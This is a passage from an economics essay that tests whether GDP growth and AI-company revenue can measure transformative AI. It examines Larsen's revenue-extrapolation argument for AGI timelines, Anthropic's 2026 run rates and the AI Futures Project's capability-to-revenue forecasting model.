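Nolan also reports that the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas argue more broadly against such growth, dismissing forecasts of double-digit rates within the next decade. They point out that becoming ten times richer in 15 years would require growth of 16.6 percent a year. The 15.4 percent in Anthropic's extreme scenario is a logarithmic rate equal to about 16.6 percent in ordinary terms, but the scenario reaches that pace only in its final year. Moll, who commented on an early draft of Anthropic's paper, thinks sustaining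 such growth would require automation to spread faster than ever before and people to keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap. It would also require enough demand for the new output, no major cyber incidents that destroy trust, and AI that improves itself through automated research.

### Three hard cases

A change could be very important and still fail most of the economic tests. The table applies them to three imaginary cases.

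| Measure | AI finds cheap cures | AI replaces workers who stay idle | AI produces a decisive weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's definitions | Pass if the change is large enough | Pass if AI can do over half of paid work | Pass if the change is large enough |
| GDP growth of 10% or more | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| AI's share of GDP | Small | Could be large | Small |
| Labor's share of income | Little change | Falls | Little change |

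Suppose AI designs a $100 pill that cures a disease that affects a million Americans a year and used to cost $50,000 per patient to treat. Medical spending falls by almost $50 billion, which lowers GDP by 0.15 percent until people spend the money on something else. If 400,000 patients return to work and each produces $100,000 a year, GDP rises by $40 billion. But if many of those saved are retired, GDP per person could fall. These changes in GDP don't measure what the cure is worth to the patients, which death rates and health surveys would capture better.

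Cures for most major diseases might be comparable to the industrial revolution, though a single cure would not be. Anthropic's model would leave out most of the benefit because it does not include the value of health or of AI's use at home. New ideas have only a small effect in the model, which contrasts with public expectations. Korinek and colleagues found that 39 percent of the Americans they surveyed thought AI would be capable of a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030.

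Suppose AI takes over a tenth of all paid work and nobody it displaces finds another job. The economy would produce the same goods and services, so GDP wouldn't change. But labor's share of income would fall from 60 to 54 percent, causing social upheaval as $1.9 trillion a year moved from workers to owners of capital.

*Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* calls such an outcome a "knife edge", because the losses from displacement would have to cancel out the productivity gains. The essay argues that this balance could not last if AI kept improving and becoming cheaper. That is plausible over decades, but even a few years of high unemployment would do serious harm.

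Anthropic's model can produce a milder version of the hard case. With widespread automation, no new tasks for people and little additional capital, GDP in 2030 is 7.2 percent above its path without AI, but total labor income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. Compensating cognitive workers in full would take 84 percent of the economy's gain. The model omits the effect of lost wages on spending, so actual GDP could rise by less, and the outcome would then be closer to the hard case.

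Military technology is a clear example of how poorly GDP measures a technology's importance. National accountants value most defense output at what it costs to produce, so a $1 billion AI system adds about the same amount to GDP whether it is useless or ends a war. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, less than 1 percent of US GDP in 1945, but nuclear weapons permanently changed relations between countries.

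Even political effects that seem irreversible may not meet Karnofsky's standard. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) warns that AI surveillance could permanently strengthen authoritarian governments against dissent, but judges that such effects fall far short of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky writes that a leap in surveillance might or might not count, depending on how it played out.

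Davidson reasons that if the world economy were certain to grow by about 3 percent a year until 2100, that would rule out transformative AI this century. This follows only if transformative AI always causes explosive growth. Under Karnofsky's definitions, AI that shifted the balance of military power could be transformative even if the world economy kept growing at 3 percent.

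## Extrapolating AI revenue to the size of the economy

If AI companies' revenue kept growing at its recent pace, it would be comparable to world GDP within a few years. Some forecasters use this projection to estimate when AI will be capable enough to transform the economy.

Thomas Larsen, a coauthor of the *AI 2027* scenario, made the argument in 2026 in three steps:

1. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for three years, reaching about $10 billion at the end of 2025, and it may continue to do so.
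2. The leading AI company will earn between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives.
3. AGI will therefore arrive between the end of 2026, when Anthropic reaches $100 billion, and the end of 2028, when it reaches $10 trillion.

AGI usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Larsen instead defines AGI as existing once AI research would slow down more without the AIs than without the humans. He thinks the argument also works for other reasonable definitions.

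Larsen himself calls the first premise dubious because he expects growth to slow at some point. He is more confident in the second, arguing that revenue reflects what AI does in the real world, whereas it is very hard to say which benchmark score would correspond to AGI.

The forecast looks precise only because it assumes tenfold annual growth, the premise he trusts less. The highest revenue in his range is 100 times the lowest. Growing from the lowest to the highest would take two years at that rate, more than four if revenue tripled each year, and almost seven if it doubled.

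### Growth before the summer of 2026

One company can grow faster than its industry by taking customers from a rival, as Anthropic did from OpenAI. You and Bye therefore combine the two companies' revenue run rates.

| | Combined run rate, $ billion | Growth since the previous row, at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | 2.1 | |
| Start of 2025 | 6.5 | 3.1 times |
| Start of 2026 | 30 | 4.7 times |
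| August 2026 | 105 | 7.5 times |

Growth this fast is very unusual, since technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue rarely even double it in a year. But the two labs' combined revenue did not grow tenfold in either 2024 or 2025.

Larsen's projection for Anthropic alone also leads to the odd result that OpenAI could make far more money by selling its computing power to Anthropic than by using it. One commenter noted that Anthropic would earn $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 and $10 trillion by the end of 2028, compared with a projected $250 billion and $800 billion for OpenAI.

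The acceleration in 2026 may be temporary, according to You and Bye. Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, became much more useful around the end of 2025, and customers rushed to buy them. OpenAI's revenue surged similarly after the release of ChatGPT, from $28 million in 2022 to an annualized $1 billion in 2023, but then only tripled in 2024.

Sales of a new product often follow an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then leveling off once most potential customers have bought it. An industry can keep growing exponentially if a new S-curve begins before the last one flattens. For AI, the next one might come from agents that complete large projects or do office work other than programming, but nobody knows how many such curves are left.

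If the labs' combined revenue tripled every year, it would equal today's world GDP in about six years. This is "not really a reasonable forecast", according to You and Bye, who use it only to argue that within six years either growth will have slowed or AI will have reshaped the economy.

### The slowdown in the third quarter

Anthropic's later figures allow a direct test of Larsen's first premise. Willison (2026) quotes the company's own run rates for 2025 to May 2026, and *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) gives those for September and October. The last column starts at $9 billion and grows steadily, tenfold a year.

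| | Anthropic's run rate, $ billion | Tenfold path, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about 9 | 9 |
| Early April 2026 | over 30 | 16 |
| May 2026 | over 47 | about 21 |
| End of July 2026 | 65 | 34 |
| End of September 2026 | about 71 | 50 |
| End of October 2026 | about 81 | 61 |

Anthropic's run rate was above the path for tenfold growth all year, but its lead shrank from almost twice the required level at the end of July to only a third above it at the end of October. To reach $100 billion by the end of December, as Larsen projected, the run rate would have to grow about 11 percent a month in November and December.

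Tenfold growth in a year equals growth of 78 percent a quarter. Recognized revenue grew about 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third, according to Nolan. If the third quarter's pace continued for a year, revenue would grow 4.6-fold.

The change was hard to see in headlines about annual growth. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reported that third-quarter revenue was more than twelve times its level a year earlier. That figure includes the spring's very fast growth, so it would stay high for several quarters even if sales stopped growing.

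Analysts disagree about what the slowdown means. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, points out that Anthropic added fewer dollars of revenue in the third quarter than in the second, and estimates that its sales barely grew between July and September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the weak quarter to Anthropic's models comparing less well with OpenAI's for a time, and mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. He expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

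Anthropic's run rate rose about 14 percent in October, which supports Mowshowitz so far, but tenfold annual growth requires 21 percent every month. One month is also weak evidence because a few busy weeks can raise the run rate by billions. Anthropic calculates it by multiplying usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription fees. The company warns in its filing that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

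Lower prices explain only a small part of the slowdown. Contract discounts and the price cuts that came with new models reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Without them, revenue would have grown about 52 percent instead of 47 percent.

### Revenue per unit of computing

A different objection to the first premise concerns computing power. An AI lab's revenue is the product of two quantities:

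Revenue = computing used to serve customers × revenue per unit of that computing

An early critic of Larsen's argument expected Anthropic's computing to roughly triple in 2027 and again in 2028. For revenue to grow tenfold each year, each unit of computing would have to earn 3.3 times as much as the year before. A lab can also move computing from training to serving customers, but if half already serves customers, moving the rest would double revenue only once and leave nothing for training the next model.

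Revenue per unit of computing can rise a great deal. Damodaran reported that Anthropic's compute costs had fallen to 48 percent of revenue, which meant that each dollar of computing brought in about five times as much revenue as before. The critic admitted surprise when Anthropic's run rate tripled in the first three months of 2026, but stood by the objection.

The increase would be harder to repeat. If computing tripled and revenue grew tenfold each year, with the unit cost of computing constant, compute costs would fall from 48 percent of revenue to 14 percent after one year and 4 percent after two. By then, customers would be paying about 23 times the cost of the computing, which would require a model that no competitor could match.

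### Would $10 trillion in revenue require AGI?

For the upper end of his range, Larsen argues that if one company's revenue were about 10 percent of world GDP, the whole AI industry's revenue would probably be 50 to 100 percent of world GDP. That would be hard to achieve without AGI.

The industry would probably be smaller than that. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic earned about a third of all generative AI revenue. If it still had a third when it earned $10 trillion, the industry would earn $30 trillion, or 25 percent of current world GDP. That would still be a large share, but it would leave more of the economy for work that AI cannot do.

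Larsen's reason for the lower end is that AGI seemed unlikely to arrive in 2026. This is a judgment about dates, not revenue, so the end of 2026 is not a result of the argument. Revenue of $100 billion is also unremarkable in itself. Another commenter noted that Walmart's annual revenue is about $700 billion and Toyota's about $330 billion, and neither company is close to AGI.

#### Revenue taken from existing products

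One reply to the Walmart comparison is that Walmart mostly captures spending that would have gone to other stores. If its sales doubled, shoppers would not be buying twice as much overall. On this view, AI revenue is better evidence of new economic activity than Walmart's sales are.

However, some AI revenue also replaces spending on existing products. Suppose an AI lab launched its own office software, search engine and online storage, and customers switched because its versions were slightly cheaper. The lab could earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year without its models doing anything that older software couldn't.

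Larsen's argument depends on whether customers are paying for work that previously required a person. Revenue from such work shows that the models can do it, even if that revenue only replaces wages. An analyst would therefore need to know what customers gave up to pay for AI, which company accounts don't report.

#### A decade of adoption

AI revenue might also reach trillions of dollars without models becoming much more capable. A third commenter estimated that the world already spends about $10 trillion a year on engineering, medical advice, legal work and similar services. Models slightly better than today's could take over much of this market if companies had another decade to build products around them.

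You and Bye make a similar point about adoption. They think that if the two labs' combined revenue passed $300 billion by August 2027 and models then stopped improving, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry.

A defender of Larsen's argument accepted the objection and proposed limiting the claim to the next few years. If one lab earned $10 trillion by 2029, there would not have been time to redesign every industry around mediocre models, so the models would have to be good enough to replace professionals almost immediately.

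This version is more convincing, but it makes the second premise depend on the first. Revenue of $10 trillion in 2029 would be strong evidence of AGI, while the same revenue in 2040 might only mean that businesses had learned to use the AI of the late 2020s. If growth slows, the argument's dates no longer hold, and reaching the revenue threshold also becomes weaker evidence of AGI.

#### Manual work

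AI models that run in data centers cannot repair a roof or install a boiler. One participant in the discussion thought a single lab's revenue could reach 10 percent of world GDP while people still did much of the skilled manual work.

Whether this is a problem depends on the definition of AGI. Larsen's definition requires AI to be more important than people only in AI research, which involves little manual work, so an AI that couldn't do manual work might qualify. If AGI has to be able to do every job, revenue from office work alone would not show that AGI had been achieved.

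If half of the world's $60 trillion in pay went to cognitive work, AI companies could bring in $10 trillion by doing all of that work for a third of the former wages. To earn $10 trillion by itself, a single lab would need the entire market or would have to charge more.

#### A company between Italy and France

Other critics have found trillions in AI revenue surprisingly small. Amodei wrote in an essay that if AI became the equivalent of a country of geniuses, AI companies and their suppliers might earn about $3 trillion a year. He explained the figure with a company that supplies labor at 20 percent of its human cost and has a quarter of the market:

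$60 trillion × 20% × 25% = $3 trillion

A commenter objected that this revenue is very little for a technology that is supposed to transform the world. It is about eight times the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and would place the AI company somewhere between Italy and France in a ranking of countries by GDP.

This again compares sales with value added. If value added were 68 percent of revenue, as in the middle estimate for Anthropic, the company would produce about $2 trillion a year and rank below Italy.

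The more important problem is that the company's revenue is a poor measure of how much work it does. At human wages, its work would cost $15 trillion, a quarter of all wages paid worldwide. If other AI companies supplied the rest of the market at the same price, AI would be doing all the world's paid work and the industry would earn $12 trillion. Work could therefore be completely transformed even if the company's revenue were no larger than the GDP of a medium-sized European country.

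This example supports Larsen's choice of $10 trillion as an upper limit. AI could be capable of doing every job while the leading company earned less than a third of that amount.

### Is the argument circular?

One critic accepted both premises for the sake of argument but rejected the way Larsen combined them. The critic parodied the reasoning with a puppy that has doubled in size in a few weeks. On this trend, the puppy will soon be bigger than a house, and only a mutant could grow that big, so the puppy must be a mutant.

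The parody is logically valid, like the original. Its flaw is that nobody would believe the puppy will keep growing unless they already thought it was a mutant. In the same way, if Anthropic needs AGI to earn $10 trillion, someone who doubts that AGI will arrive by 2028 should also doubt the revenue forecast, so the forecast can't change their mind about AGI.

Defenders of the argument gave two replies. The first is that people know how big dogs get, whereas AI has no such obvious limit, because it could in principle do everything people do. This may be true, but it is a separate argument for AGI that doesn't depend on revenue.

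The second reply is that Larsen's claim is about the speed of improvement, measured by revenue. Without the term AGI, the claim is that Claude will take over large parts of the economy within a few years if current growth continues. The critic agreed that this wording removes the problem. The new wording also makes clear that the conclusion extrapolates the trend and is not additional evidence for it.

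Revenue that a company has already earned is real evidence, however. Suppose someone thinks at the start of a year that there is a 20 percent chance of AGI within three years. They expect the leading lab's revenue to grow ninefold that year with a probability of 50 percent if AGI is that close, and 20 percent if it isn't. After seeing ninefold growth, they should raise their estimate:

(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 38%

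The estimate almost doubles but stays well below certainty. The calculation does not use the projected revenue for 2028. By the same reasoning, a sharp slowdown would lower the estimate.

A forecaster responding to an earlier proposal to extrapolate revenue raised a related problem. Fast-growing startups normally slow down, and none has ever grown as large as the world economy. Anyone extrapolating from their history would therefore conclude that AGI never arrives. Predicting when AI companies will depart from this pattern requires a view of what their models will be able to do.

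### Revenue as a function of capability

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has built that step into its model. The group forecasts a milestone called Automated Coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added revenue as one of three ways to estimate when this will happen. The method has four steps:

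1. Estimate how the leading AI developer's annualized revenue has risen with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score.
2. Guess how much revenue the company will have when it first reaches Automated Coder.
3. Calculate the index score that corresponds to this revenue.
4. Use the rest of the model to predict when AI will reach that score.

Revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which gives this formula:

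Future revenue = current revenue × 10^(points gained ÷ 15)

The project put the index at 161 in August, when Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion. If revenue rose tenfold with every 15 points, it would be $650 billion at a score of 176 and $6.5 trillion at 191. If Automated Coder corresponded to $1 trillion, AI would have to gain about 18 points, which would take 14 months at the project's estimate of 15 points a year. If it corresponded to $10 trillion, reaching it would take another year.

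This formula improves on Larsen's version by tying changes in revenue growth to the pace of AI progress. If companies built data centers more slowly and the index rose only 7.5 points a year, revenue would grow about 3.2-fold a year instead of tenfold. If AI sped up research and the index rose 30 points a year, the formula would give hundredfold annual growth. Customers could hardly adopt AI that fast, so the formula is less believable when progress is very rapid.

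The capability trend has some outside support. Epoch AI, which publishes the index, reports that the best models' scores have risen 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the formula gives 8.6-fold revenue growth per year.

The AI Futures Project expects slower growth, with a median estimate for current revenue growth of 5 to 7 times a year. With the index rising 15 points a year, a tenfold increase in revenue would take 18 to 21 points instead of 15. The forecasters lowered their estimate because they think growth will soon slow, and the third quarter's pace of 4.6 times a year was already slightly below their range.

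The project lists several weaknesses of its method. Revenue also depends on how much computing a company uses to serve customers and on its profit margin, both of which the formula omits. Even if both stayed the same, revenue might not rise exponentially with the index. It is also unclear what revenue would correspond to Automated Coder, and revenue measures coding ability less directly than tests of the programming tasks that AI can complete.

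For these reasons, the forecasters give more weight to another method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They find it somewhat encouraging that the three methods produced similar dates, but they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

Another weakness is that the formula uses only the leading company's revenue and the overall level of AI capability. A competitor's progress raises the capability index but can lower the leader's sales. If Mowshowitz is right about the third quarter, Anthropic's growth slowed partly because OpenAI's models had improved. Using the combined revenue of several labs would avoid part of this problem.

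The past data also can't show that capability causes revenue growth. The index has risen about 15 points a year while Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, so a formula using only the date would fit revenue about as well as one using the index. A period when only one trend slowed would be more informative.

### Using value added and a growing world economy

Larsen's $10 trillion threshold is about 8.3 percent of current world GDP, but it is measured in revenue, while GDP measures value added. The world economy will also be larger by the time any company earns that much. A more consistent threshold would be value added equal to 8.3 percent of world GDP in the year the company reaches it.

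The number of years until then is:

Years = ln(target ÷ current value added) ÷ ln(yearly growth of AI ÷ yearly growth of the economy)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, the target is $10 trillion, and both growth rates are multiples, such as 3 for a tripling and 1.05 for 5 percent growth. The table starts with Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion at the end of October 2026. It assumes that value added stays at 68 percent of revenue and that world GDP grows 5 percent a year, including inflation.

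| Yearly growth in revenue | $10 trillion in revenue | Value added of 8.3% of world GDP | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | December 2028 | February 2029 | 3 months |
| 7 times | April 2029 | July 2029 | 3 months |
| 5 times | October 2029 | March 2030 | 4 months |
| 3 times | March 2031 | October 2031 | 7 months |
| 2 times | October 2033 | November 2034 | 13 months |
| 1.5 times | September 2038 | mid-2041 | 2.7 years |

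The corrections matter little if revenue grows as fast as Larsen supposed, because a few months of growth make up the difference. The growth rate matters much more. If revenue triples each year instead of growing tenfold, the date is more than two years later, and if it only doubles, almost six years later.

The 68 percent is uncertain. Leaving out Anthropic's own research would reduce it to about 30 percent and delay the date by another four months at tenfold growth, or nine months at threefold growth. But if revenue per unit of computing rose as much as the first premise requires, purchases would become a small part of revenue, and value added would be close to 100 percent of it.

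AI might also make world GDP grow faster than 5 percent a year. If GDP grew 30 percent a year and AI revenue tripled annually, Anthropic would reach the 8.3 percent threshold in January 2033 instead of October 2031. A company's share of GDP can therefore rise more slowly when AI is transforming the economy.

The same corrections apply to You and Bye's figure of six years. If the two labs' combined revenue tripled every year, it would equal today's world GDP after 6.4 years. If their value added is 68 percent of revenue, it would take 7.1 years to match the rest of a growing world economy.

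A gradual slowdown has a far larger effect. You and Bye describe a typical path in which annual growth slows from tripling to doubling, then to 50 percent, and finally to between 20 and 30 percent. If the first three rates each last a year and growth then stays at 25 percent, combined revenue would be $2.3 trillion in August 2033, compared with $230 trillion if it kept tripling. On the slower path, the labs' value added would not match the rest of the economy until about 2060.

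AI's sales growth would run into a limit on spending even before sales approached the size of the economy. If the labs' combined revenue tripled every year, it would rise from $8.5 trillion in August 2030 to $25.5 trillion in August 2031. If 68 percent of that revenue were value added, the labs would add $11.6 trillion of value added in one year. The world economy, growing at 5 percent, would add only about $7.3 trillion. The other $4.3 trillion could come only from AI products replacing that much of other companies' output or making the world economy grow faster than it otherwise would.
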